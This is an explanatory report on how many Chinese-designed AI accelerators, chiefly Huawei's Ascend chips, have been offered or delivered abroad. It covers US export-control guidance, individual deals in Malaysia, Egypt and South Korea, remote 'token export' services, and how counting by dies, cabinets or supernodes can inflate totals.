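# How Many Chinese AI Chips Are Sold Abroad, and How That Compares with Frontier AI Clusters

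## What counts as an exported Chinese AI chip, and why the records are incomplete

Chinese AI chips are processors that companies in China design for training and running AI models. Most stay in China, but since 2025 Huawei, the telecommunications company that makes the most of them, has offered some to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Nobody publishes how many have left the country. The number is probably small, because the reported offers are for a few thousand chips and Huawei describes its foreign supply as limited.

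Governments act on incomplete information about these exports. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said in a speech that a national AI project would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. A day later David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited reports of the speech as a reason to repeal an American export rule (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*). The deputy minister's office then retracted the remark, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

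### The hardware and its makers

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs many simple multiplications at once. These multiplications make up most of the work of training a model, which means setting its internal numbers from data, and of running it afterwards. The research group Epoch AI points out that people use "chip" to mean either a die, which is one piece of silicon, or the finished package, which holds one or more dies beside stacks of fast memory. The package is the better unit for counting exports because it is what makers sell. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two logic dies, so a count of dies would record each 910C sold as two chips.

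A server is a computer built for a data centre. An AI server commonly holds eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. A cluster is a large group of servers connected by a fast network so they can all work on the same job. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of accelerators, according to Epoch AI, and clusters for running models can be even larger. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. A few thousand chips, enough for a respectable national computing centre, would be about two per cent of that number.

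Seven Chinese makers matter for the count. According to figures from the market-research firm IDC, reported by The Standard (2026), Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, or 28 per cent of a market of about two million. T-Head, the chip-design unit of the e-commerce company Alibaba, had 7 per cent. Cambricon, a specialist in AI processors, had 5 per cent, Kunlunxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu, had 4, and Hygon, which also makes conventional server processors, had 3. Huawei shipped about one and a half times as many as those four together. The other two makers are Moore Threads and Biren, which design graphics processors (GPUs) similar in kind to Nvidia's. Nvidia, the American company whose chips set the world standard, still held 34 per cent of the Chinese market.

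### The counting rule

An exported Chinese AI chip is an accelerator that a Chinese company designed and that has physically left mainland China, either on its own or inside a machine. An exported server with eight Ascend chips counts as eight exported chips.

The rule classifies a chip by who designed it because requiring the silicon to come from China would exclude the 910C, one of Huawei's main products. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the 910C contains logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Because the rule refers to mainland China, a chip that Huawei ships to Hong Kong counts as exported, although American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

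The count excludes servers that Chinese manufacturers build around Nvidia chips. If a Chinese company sells a server with eight Nvidia chips to a bank in Jakarta, trade statistics would correctly record a server export, but no Chinese AI chips have been exported. The scarce component came from Nvidia, so the sale is not evidence of whether Huawei or Cambricon can supply the world.

Remote use of chips in China should be listed separately from the main count of exports, because it gives foreign customers Chinese computing power without any chips leaving the country. In July 2025, Huawei was offering a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B* (2025), which summarised reporting by Bloomberg. To make the offer more attractive, Huawei added remote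 access to a CloudMatrix 384, a machine in China that joins 384 of its newer 910C chips. It did not have enough 910Cs to export. If a Saudi agency had bought the 910Bs and taken delivery, those chips would have counted as exports. The agency's remote use of the CloudMatrix would have added nothing to the count, and Huawei could have ended the access at any time.

Chips that Huawei installs in its own data centres abroad also need a separate line, because they leave China without being sold. Suppose Huawei ships 500 Ascend chips to a site in Singapore and rents out computing there by the hour. The chips add to the computing power outside China, but Huawei still decides who uses them and whether they stay. An estimate based on shipments would include these 500 chips and one based on sales would not, so two careful estimates could differ without either being wrong. If Huawei later sold the site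 and its equipment to a local operator, the 500 would move into the main count.

American regulators have struggled with the same distinction because they worry about Chinese companies renting American chips in third countries. The US Commerce Department used to advise that a company selling computing capacity exports nothing, because it ships nothing to the user. In November 2026 the department issued a rule that requires licences for many such arrangements, a shift that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as significant and legally uncertain. Remote use can matter as much as possession for policy, but it is a different quantity, and a combined total would not show which had grown.

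### Why nobody publishes a total

Huawei, which is not publicly listed, does not publish its total AI chip exports or break down Ascend sales by country. Its most direct statement came in September 2026 from Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen. Xu said that Huawei could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international launch, but that it supplied limited volumes to "some countries where demand is particularly strong". According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Xu did not elaborate, so the quantities and destinations of the exports Huawei reports are unknown.

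Huawei publishes some shipment totals, but they are little help in estimating exports. It has shipped more than 1,000 AI computing systems to more than 370 customers, according to Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*, and each system contains hundreds of chips. Eight systems the size of a CloudMatrix 384 would hold 3,072 chips, about as many as the reported foreign offers. Eight systems sold abroad would be too few to notice in a total of more than 1,000.

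Outside estimates have the same weakness. IDC measures shipments within China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Exports of 3,000 chips would be 0.2 per cent of that, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Customs records do not identify these exports either, because they classify machines by what they do, not by who designed the processor inside.

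Buyers also have reasons to say little. The United States has warned them that using Ascend chips may break American law. Lim reports that in May 2025 China's commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for any organisation or person that helps carry out the American measures. For a foreign ministry, silence is safer than announcing a Huawei purchase, which invites trouble with the United States, or announcing that it rejected Huawei because of the American warning, which may invite trouble with China.

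True exports may still be lower than reported ones. According to The Straits Times, Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to spread Chinese technology abroad. Huawei therefore benefits from talk of foreign interest even if no chips are sold. The Malaysian speech led to headlines about a deployment for which no chips had been sold. There is no good way to tell in advance whether unreported deliveries outweigh publicized ones that never happened.

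### The American guidance of May 2025

The warning came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. On 13 May 2025, BIS published a press release and a legal guidance document, which are easy to confuse.

Only the press release's wording changed. Its first version said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American export controls, as The Japan Times reported. China protested that this undermined the trade truce the two countries had just reached in Geneva. The phrase was gone by 21 May, when Lim wrote about the dispute. The replacement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to alerting industry to "the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models.

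The legal theory is in the other document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), and it reaches a long way. General Prohibition 10 is a clause of the US export regulations that works somewhat like a ban on handling stolen goods. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service an item that falls under the regulations while knowing that somebody has violated them, or is about to, in connection with that item. BIS applies it to Chinese chips in four steps:

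1. Advanced Chinese chips probably fall under American export law even though nobody made them in America. Their designers probably used American software or technology, or the factory used equipment that derives from it, and the "foreign direct product rule" extends American law to foreign goods of that kind.
2. The companies involved therefore probably needed American licences, both to send the design files to the factory and to send the finished chips back to the designer.
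3. Unless they had those licences, the making of the chip involved a violation.
4. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. BIS has now told the whole world that a violation is highly probable, so a later buyer can hardly plead ignorance.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The same presumption covers any chip above the American performance threshold from a company headquartered in China, so buyers of the newer Ascend 950 are not exempt just because the guidance doesn't name it. Possible penalties include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. BIS makes one exception, for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse or test what it can do. That would cover a laboratory that takes a 910C apart, but not a government that runs a pilot service on a rack of them.

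Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, compares the fourth step with the American treatment of aircraft after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. BIS published a list of planes that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of its rules, which put any company that later serviced one of them on notice. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, concludes that a company may be liable if it handles an advanced Chinese chip and cannot show that BIS authorised the chip's production. Under the guidance, buyers should ask their supplier to confirm this authorisation, but it is hard to see how a customer of Huawei, which has been on an American blacklist since 2019, could get that confirmation.

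For a foreign buyer, losing export privileges is a more practical threat than prosecution. An American prosecutor would have trouble reaching a civil servant in Kuala Lumpur, but nearly every buyer of AI hardware also depends on American chips, software or network equipment. The prohibition can also affect buyers through their suppliers. BIS officials have told industry groups that a company breaks it by exporting a part that somebody else will build into a server containing such a chip, or by updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since a company that sells a part for the server is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip, but a cautious American supplier may still refuse the business.

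A related provision, which Lichtenbaum cites in a footnote, also prohibits negotiations to facilitate the forbidden activities. On that reading, a buyer takes a legal risk by confirming that talks are under way, even before any chips arrive. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, reports that Malaysia was again considering Huawei chips in September 2026. The news came from people who were not authorised to speak, nothing had been signed, and no quantity was given. Stan adds that no government had yet tested the American warning by publicly defying it.

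The guidance very probably still applies. The main doubt was about its legal basis, because BIS published it on the day it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. For the next year and a half, it was unclear which parts of that system survived. The interim rule of November 2026 removed much of the doubt. It formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls a major development. The first step of the argument against Ascend chips relies on that foreign direct product rule. The announcement from BIS (2026) concerns remote access to American technology and does not mention Huawei, so the conclusion that the guidance still applies is inferred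 from the surviving rule, not officially confirmed.

The November rule may even have made things worse for some buyers. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent. The stated reason is a heightened risk that chips sent to those countries will be diverted to prohibited users, which is more of a concern for American chips than for Chinese ones. But if Ascend chips fall under American export law, as BIS maintains, a shipment of 910Cs to Malaysia would seem to need an American licence regardless of how Huawei had them made.

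## Reported offers, bids and deliveries abroad

Huawei has pitched Ascend chips to buyers in at least six foreign countries since 2025. There are several figures for offers but none for deliveries. No buyer in the reported cases has acknowledged receiving a chip, although Huawei says it supplies some countries, which it has not named.

Sorting cases into five stages helps separate offers from deliveries. A case is offered once Huawei or a partner has proposed a sale, for example by bidding in a tender. It is evaluated when an identified buyer is seriously considering the chips, and contracted when both sides have signed. Delivered means the chips have left mainland China for the buyer, and operating means the buyer is using them. Only cases in the last two stages add to the number of exported chips. Each case belongs at the furthest stage supported by evidence from someone in a position to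 know, which is often a stage or two earlier than the one reported in headlines.

### The offers of 2025

Most of what is known about Huawei's approaches to the Gulf and Thailand comes from one July 2025 Bloomberg article, which Advisor Perspectives republished. About half a dozen anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Huawei was offering its older 910B chip in the "low thousands", but the exact number in each pitch was unclear.

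Possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had shown no interest. The state of the talks in Thailand was unclear. Saudi Arabia seemed open to a purchase, and one anonymous person described conversations with the Saudi Data & AI Authority as advanced. The authority's spokesperson said the matter was outside its current scope, which neither confirms nor denies the talks. Saudi Arabia can be counted as having evaluated a purchase, but only on the basis of that one person's account.

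These people knew that no deal was final in July 2025. Thirteen months later, *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell these chips abroad without completing a deal. The Saudi talks had apparently led to no sale by then, or at least none that reporters had noticed.

The number reported for Malaysia that same year is firmer, but there is less evidence of a sale. In a May 2025 speech, the deputy minister presented a programme to adapt language models such as DeepSeek's for local use and run them on Ascend chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had pursued a deal there for some 3,000 chips. Huawei denied any sale in Malaysia and told Lim that the government had bought none. According to Advisor Perspectives, it also said it had not shipped any, which would also rule out chips for Huawei's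 own data centres. These statements cover only the period before Huawei made them. The Malaysian government distanced itself from the project, which Bloomberg called private and whose status was unclear by July. No public evidence shows that the 3,000 chips got past the first stage.

### Malaysia's sovereign cloud

The Malaysian plan of 2026 is a separate project with a different buyer. The government's 2026 budget included RM2 billion (just under US$500 million) for a "sovereign AI cloud", a computing service that would keep classified information and personal data in the country and under Malaysian law. By September 2026 the government was seriously evaluating Huawei's chips as the project's main hardware, according to *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. The chip under evaluation was the 910C. Huawei's newer 950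 line was still in limited production.

The people who told Bloomberg about the evaluation did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy. One of them, who was familiar with conversations inside the administration, said the government regarded the decision as purely commercial. This person was closer to the buyer than most sources on Ascend exports, but the government had not yet decided. The prime minister's office, the digital ministry and Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg.

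On 18 November, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump announced that their countries would cooperate on the same cloud, with US$50 million in American support, about a tenth of the budget, and the possible participation of American technology companies. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports that the terms leave Malaysia in charge of design, procurement and operation, and that any American company must still go through the country's procurement process and sign an agreement.

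These terms do not exclude Huawei, but they make a purchase of 910Cs less likely, since Malaysia would be taking American money for a cloud built on chips that Washington has told the world not to use. Splitting the project between suppliers would also be awkward, because the American guidance would make a company such as Nvidia or Microsoft wary of working on a site that also held Ascend chips. The case remains classed as "evaluated", based on evidence from before the American agreement.

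### The Egyptian bid

Egypt is the best documented case, because Bloomberg reporter Mackenzie Hawkins saw documents as well as talking to people for her article of 26 August 2026. Huawei answered an Egyptian government tender with a proposal to export 2,008 chips and finish the work in twelve months. Of these, 1,408 would be Ascend 950-series chips for a cloud that would train models. The other 600, either 950-series chips or the older 910B, would go into two inference clusters, which run models after training. Stan identifies the top-end chip as the 950DT, while Lianhe Zaobao's *华为投标埃及算力中心项目 据报已引起华盛顿警觉*, a Chinese-language account of the Bloomberg article, specifies only the series. The centres would serve military, surveillance and other government users, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026).

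Documents of this kind are good evidence of what Huawei offered, but they do not show whether Egypt accepted. Huawei declined to comment, and Egypt's foreign ministry did not respond.

Huawei's prospects in Egypt worsened in the weeks after the bid, though not decisively. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo at the start of September, where he and President Sisi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI but signed no concrete agreements, according to an AFP report in The Times of Israel, *Egypt to build $1b AI data center with Nvidia tech*. The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met a group of American data-centre developers. The same minister presented a project based on Nvidia hardware, an announcement that Khaleej Times' *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology* (2026) dates to 9 September. The project is to start with a US$200 million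 facility drawing 20 megawatts and eventually reach 200 megawatts and US$1 billion.

The Times of Israel ran this under a headline about the United States squeezing out China, but the article reports no decision on Huawei's bid. The two projects look different, and Egypt could do both. A partnership of Vodafone Business, the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa, will build the Nvidia centre, and the first phase will last three years. Huawei was bidding for a government system that it would complete in one year. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA*, written after Xi's visit, describes a government that wants capital and technology from both sides and does not want to rule out either too early. It adds that the joint Chinese-Egyptian declaration covers data centres and semiconductors, and that there was no public evidence of a formal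 American counter-offer.

The bid therefore stays in the "offered" category, with 2,008 chips and no known award. Even a quick decision in Huawei's favour would not have changed the count much by December, because a twelve-month build starting in September 2026 would end in September 2027, although some chips would arrive earlier.

*US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* (2026), a commentary on the site ChinaTechNews.com, names iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under American sanctions, as Huawei's partner in the offer. iFlytek's part appears to be recognition software. If the deal goes ahead and iFlytek delivers that software preinstalled on machines containing Ascend chips, anyone counting the chips later would have to check whether those are among the 2,008 or additional to them. A commentary is weak evidence for the partnership, so this possibility does not justify raising the number now.

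### South Korea

Huawei has been publicly preparing its South Korean launch for about a year. In late 2025 Balian Wang, then head of Huawei Korea, announced that the Ascend 950 would go on sale there in 2026. Wang said the company would sell whole clusters rather than single chips and was already talking to customers and partners, according to Segye Ilbo's *화웨이, 2026년 한국에 자체 HBM 탑재한 최신 AI 칩 출시*.

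Industry sources told the Korean newspaper ETNews that by July 2026 Huawei was aiming to launch in Korea in the fourth quarter and had chosen two distributors, one of them the security company SK Shieldus. *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장* (정, 2026) also describes technical training, work on prices, and a separate brand name that Huawei was considering for the Korean market. Huawei now intended to sell single 950PR and 950DT chips after all, along with the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which can hold up to 8,192 of them. 정 expected Korean customers' unease about Chinese products to remain an obstacle.

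On 24 November, an audience member at a Seoul business breakfast asked Winston Jiang, who now heads Huawei Korea, when the Ascend chips would arrive. According to *한국화웨이 총괄 "하모니OS 탑재 단말기 올해 1억대 돌파"* (방, 2026), he answered "세일즈중", roughly "we're in sales". He did not name a customer or give any numbers, so this could mean that Huawei is closing orders or that it is still making presentations.

Three days later the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported that deliveries had begun. Its article, *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026), cites the trade publication DigiTimes and says that Huawei has moved from preparation to commercial sales. But ETNews had already reported all the supporting details in July: the distributor agreements, the technical training, the pricing and SK Shieldus. The article gives no buyer, quantity or shipping date. DigiTimes may have had separate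 information, but a launch plan and a one-word answer could account for everything in the Russian article.

A few Ascend chips could plausibly have reached South Korea by December. Huawei has an office there with about 220 employees, and 방 reports that companies in the LG and Samsung groups already use its storage equipment on a considerable scale. A test machine for one of these customers would be a natural first sale. Ascend chips are on offer in South Korea, but the report of deliveries is unconfirmed and includes no number.

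Huawei has not reached the first stage in Latin America. Stan reports that the head of Huawei's cloud business in the region told the South China Morning Post that the company was studying whether to sell the chips there.

### Computing that foreigners use without importing chips

The 2025 offers included remote access to the CloudMatrix 384 only as an extra, but by the end of 2026 remote computing on Ascend chips had become a business in its own right.

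In mid-November a cluster of 950DT chips began operating for customers abroad in Shantou, a port city in southern China. It cost a billion yuan, about US$150 million, and is located at a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Foreign users send their data to the cluster and receive the results by cable, while all the chips remain in China. The Chinese companies involved call this "token export", after the fragments of text that language models process and generate. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which retells a South China Morning Post report, therefore uses the word "export" in its headline.

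Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers on 30 November, two months after the Chinese launch. This service is harder to classify because TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) does not give the chips' location, and Huawei has cloud data centres in 34 countries, according to 방. Any chips in a foreign centre would go on the separate line for Huawei's own installations.

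Wherever its chips are located, the service gives Huawei a reason to sell fewer chips abroad. Tom's Hardware argued in September that pushing hardware sales worldwide made little sense for a company that could barely meet demand at home, and suggested that offering cloud access to academic and research customers would be a better way to win users for Huawei's software. A foreign university can now rent Ascend chips for a week to test whether its models run on them, instead of needing chips shipped to it.

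### Eric Xu's "limited volumes"

The evidence so far comes from reporters, unnamed insiders and local managers. Xu's September 2026 remark about limited volumes for some countries carries more weight because, as a rotating chairman, he is in a position to know whether Huawei exports Ascend chips. In the French version of the Reuters report carried by Boursorama, he uses the present tense to describe existing supplies, not a plan.

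The press accounts seem to contradict him. In August, Stan wrote that a sale to Egypt would be the first confirmed Ascend export. Lianhe Zaobao called it potentially the first known case. In September, The Business Times wrote that a Malaysian purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones.

Xu and the reporters can all be right, because the reporters were describing what had become public and Xu was describing Huawei's business. For example, if a private company in Central Asia had bought 200 chips without announcing it, Xu would know about the sale and Bloomberg might not, but the sentence about governments would still be true.

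Xu's statement may be weaker evidence of foreign sales than it appears. Xu named no country or chip model, and "supply" could include equipment in Huawei's own foreign data centres, or even remote computing. Huawei also had an interest in telling Chinese customers who are waiting for chips that exports are small, while assuring foreign customers that it does export.

Some Ascend chips have likely gone abroad. An executive who invented exports would gain little and would invite American officials to look for the buyers. But Xu's remark supports only a number above zero, with no indication of whether it is closer to 500 or 5,000. The remark also doesn't strengthen the evidence for any of the named cases, since he may not have been talking about any of them. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei will offer the new chips only in China, but this shouldn't be read as zero exports, because the same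 article quotes Xu on the limited volumes that go elsewhere.

The resulting record has one entry at the delivered stage, and it is the entry with the least detail.

| Country | Date | Model | Number of chips | Furthest supported stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | July 2025 | 910B | "Low thousands", possibly for all three 2025 pitches together | Offered; no interest | Advisor Perspectives |
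| Saudi Arabia | July 2025 | 910B | As above | Evaluated, on one person's word | Advisor Perspectives |
| Thailand | July 2025 | 910B | As above | Offered | Advisor Perspectives |
| Malaysia, private project | May 2025 | Ascend, model not given | About 3,000 | Offered; Huawei denied any sale or shipment | Lim; Advisor Perspectives |
| Malaysia, sovereign cloud | September 2026 | 910C | Unknown | Evaluated | The Business Times |
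| Egypt | August 2026 | 950 series; 950 series or 910B | 1,408 and 600 | Offered | Stan |
| South Korea | July to November 2026 | 950PR and 950DT | Unknown | Offered; unconfirmed report of deliveries | 정; 방 |
| Unnamed countries | September 2026 | Not given | "Limited volumes" | Delivered, according to Huawei | Boursorama |

All of these cases involve Huawei. Any exports by Cambricon, Hygon or other Chinese makers would add to the total, as would chips in appliances that Chinese AI developers such as Zhipu sell with their models preinstalled.

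### How one deal becomes several

Adding up the numbers in press reports would give a badly inflated total. For the Egyptian bid, Stan and elDiarioAR each report 2,008 chips, Lianhe Zaobao reports 1,408 and 600, and Al Eqtisadiah leads with 1,408. Counting each article as a separate bid would give 7,432 chips, and no chips from this bid are known to have left China. Even a tally based on one article could count the 600 inference chips twice. They may be either 950-series or 910B, and listing them under both models would bring the total to 2,608.

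Huawei was short of chips when it made its three offers in 2025, and may well have been offering the same few thousand to whichever buyer accepted first. In that case, if "low thousands" means 3,000, at most 3,000 chips could have left China, rather than the 9,000 reached by adding the offers together.

Nobody has reported a South Korean order of any size, but readers could mistake a product specification for a shipment. 정 wrote in July that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds up to 8,192 chips. A few days later Uko (2026), in *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*, repeated the news under a headline that gave 8,192 accelerators "per deployment". A reader who combined that headline with November's report that deliveries had begun could conclude that South Korea had received 8,192 chips, about four times the Egyptian bid. Sales through distributors could also be counted twice. If SK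 Shieldus bought 100 chips from Huawei and sold them to a Korean bank, Huawei and SK Shieldus could each truthfully announce the sale of 100 chips.

In Malaysia, officials described both the 2025 programme and the 2026 cloud as "sovereign" AI, so the two are easy to confuse. The figure of 3,000 chips is for the 2025 programme, and nobody has published a figure for the 2026 cloud.

The way to avoid double counting is to keep one entry for each buyer and project, trace every article to the original report, and update the entry's stage when new evidence arrives. If Egypt signed a contract in January, took delivery in June and opened the centre in the autumn, the same 2,008 chips would make the news three more times. The entry's stage would change each time, but its chip count would stay at 2,008 unless the order changed.

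## How machines with many accelerators change the count

Keeping one entry per buyer prevents a deal from being counted twice, but each entry still needs a chip count, and Huawei often describes its products in larger units. One of these is the supernode, which Huawei calls a "SuperPoD". It is a group of accelerators connected by a network so fast that they work as one machine. A SuperPoD may contain eight accelerators or more than a thousand, and one SuperPoD model contains none.

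### From the die to the cluster

The newer Ascend 950 has two logic dies, like the 910C, according to Epoch AI, so the number of chips is half the number of dies. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which retells Bloomberg reporting, gives Huawei's plans for 2026 as about 600,000 finished 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips, just over half of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for the same year.

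Huawei's software documentation can lead to the same error. *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* describes servers with eight modules, each made of two "Ascend AI Processors", which makes 16 processors per server. The complete machine has 48 of these servers, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme*, and Huawei advertises it as having 384 chips, or eight per server. The "processors" in the documentation are therefore almost certainly dies. A foreign data centre that counted them as accelerators would list 768 for one complete machine.

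The next unit is the card, a circuit board that carries the chip and plugs into a server. Developing Telecoms reports that Huawei's Atlas 350 card uses the Ascend 950PR and that customers can link up to four of these cards. For Huawei's current data-centre products, a count of cards can usually be read as a count of chips. Asian news reports use the words interchangeably. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) lists 4,096 "cards" in the new Atlas 960 SuperPoD, while TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) lists 4,096 "chips".

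Huawei's server for ordinary companies, the Atlas 850, has the usual eight NPUs ("neural processing units", Huawei's term for AI accelerators). Customers can connect up to 128 of these servers, for a total of 1,024 NPUs. Confusingly, Developing Telecoms calls the Atlas 850 a SuperPoD too.

Servers sit in racks, which Huawei calls cabinets. Counting accelerators by cabinet is less reliable because some cabinets contain only network equipment. The machine behind CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 cabinets. Twelve of them hold four servers each, or 32 accelerators per cabinet, and the other four hold the network equipment that connects them. Multiplying all 16 cabinets by 32 would give 512 accelerators, a third more than the actual 384. The number per cabinet also varies by model. Huawei's specifications for the Atlas 950 list 64 accelerators and 16 ordinary processors in one compute cabinet.

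Counts can also go wrong by including ordinary processors. CloudMatrix 384 has 192 of them alongside its 384 accelerators, according to 环球网's *华为云基于CloudMatrix384的昇腾AI云服务全面上线* (2025). A customs form or press release could therefore accurately list the machine as having 576 "processors".

The supernode is the next unit above the cabinet. CloudMatrix 384 and the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD share the same hardware. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, described CloudMatrix 384 as a cloud service that Huawei built on the Atlas 900 A3. If one article about a site mentions CloudMatrix 384 and another mentions the Atlas 900 A3, a list that includes both would count the same 384 chips twice.

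The largest unit is the cluster. Huawei's cloud division said in 2025 that it could link 432 CloudMatrix machines into a cluster of up to 160,000 cards (at 384 cards per machine, the exact total is 165,888). For the Atlas 950 generation, dpa-AFX (2026) gives a maximum of 256,000 cards. Both numbers are limits on what the network can support, not evidence that anyone has bought a cluster of that size.

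### The largest size and the size someone buys

The difference between the largest size a design allows and the size a customer buys matters just as much for a single supernode. The table compares the largest configurations Xu announced in September 2025 with the sizes in 2026 reports.

| Machine | Accelerator | Compute cabinets | Network cabinets | Maximum announced in 2025 | Size reported in 2026 |
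|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix 384) | 910C | 12 | 4 | 384 | 384 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 950DT | 128 | 32 | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 960 series | 176 | 44 | 15,488 | 4,096 |

The Atlas 950 row shows how far a machine's stated maximum can be from what the displayed machine supports. Huawei (2026) repeated the maximum of 8,192 accelerators when it presented the machine to foreign customers in Barcelona in March. In July it displayed a real one in Shanghai, which supported 1,024 accelerators in cabinets of 64, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套* (2026). In September, Xinhua treated 1,024 as the existing maximum when it described the Atlas 960's 4,096 as an increase.

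Huawei may have scaled the design down, or it may be releasing the smaller version first. The analyst Rui Ma, cited by dpa-AFX, noted that the 4,096-chip machine looked smaller than the configuration Huawei had outlined earlier, and thought this raised questions about the company's plans for scaling up. Tom's Hardware still gave the figure as 15,488 in its September coverage. Someone using that figure would count nearly four times as many chips for each Atlas 960 sold as someone using Xinhua's.

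Even 1,024 chips is a maximum. Developing Telecoms reports that the Atlas 950 grows in steps of 64 chips, so a customer can start with a single compute cabinet, which is what Huawei's specifications for the "Atlas 950 SuperPoD" describe. If a South Korean company announced that it had bought one, a sensible entry would be 64 to 1,024 chips until someone reported the number of cabinets. The count would be 8,192 only if Huawei had begun selling the version it announced in 2025.

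Huawei defines a SuperPoD as several computing nodes with a fast connection and shared memory addresses, so that they behave like one computer. The definition doesn't require any accelerators. The TaiShan 950 SuperPoD, which Xu announced at the same event, uses up to 32 of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs instead and is meant to replace mainframes in banks. A reported sale of a Huawei SuperPoD to a foreign bank therefore might not add any AI chips to the count.

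Other Chinese makers use "supernode" just as loosely. Almost every major computing vendor presented supernodes at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, and the number of cards varied by product, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). One came from the telecommunications company ZTE, which worked with several chip designers, including Biren. An estimator needs to know whose accelerators such a machine contains, as well as how many.

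### Small inference parts

Huawei also sells Ascend processors that are far too small for a data centre. The Atlas 200 is a module for cameras, robots and drones. It contains one Ascend 310, a chip from 2018, and typically draws 5.5 to 8 watts, according to Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution Data* (2021). It performs at most 11 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *深耕根技术 跃升智能化 华为重磅亮相2026世界智能产业博览会* (张, 2026) gives a maximum of 800 trillion for one card in the Atlas 900 A3, so matching one 910C would take about 70 Atlas 200s.

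Suppose a foreign city buys 2,000 traffic cameras with these modules inside, plus one 64-chip cabinet to train models on the footage. A report that the city had imported 2,064 Ascend processors would be accurate, but it would make the order look bigger than Huawei's whole bid in Egypt. Together, the cameras would have about as much computing power as 27 Ascend 910C chips. They should be listed separately, and only the cabinet's 64 chips should go into the main count.

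A machine shouldn't be left out of the main count just because it is sold for inference. Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR for recommendation systems and for the stage of inference in which a model processes its input. But it uses the same logic dies as the 950DT, the version for training, and Xu gave the same peak speed for both chips. The two differ mainly in memory. A cabinet of 950PRs therefore belongs in the main count, with the chip model noted beside it.

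### The formula

Once each unit is clear, the count is a sum over the different configurations in an order:

N = Σ (mᵢ × aᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the number of machines of configuration i, and aᵢ is the number of accelerators in each. For a buyer with six eight-chip servers and four 64-chip cabinets, N = (6 × 8) + (4 × 64) = 304.

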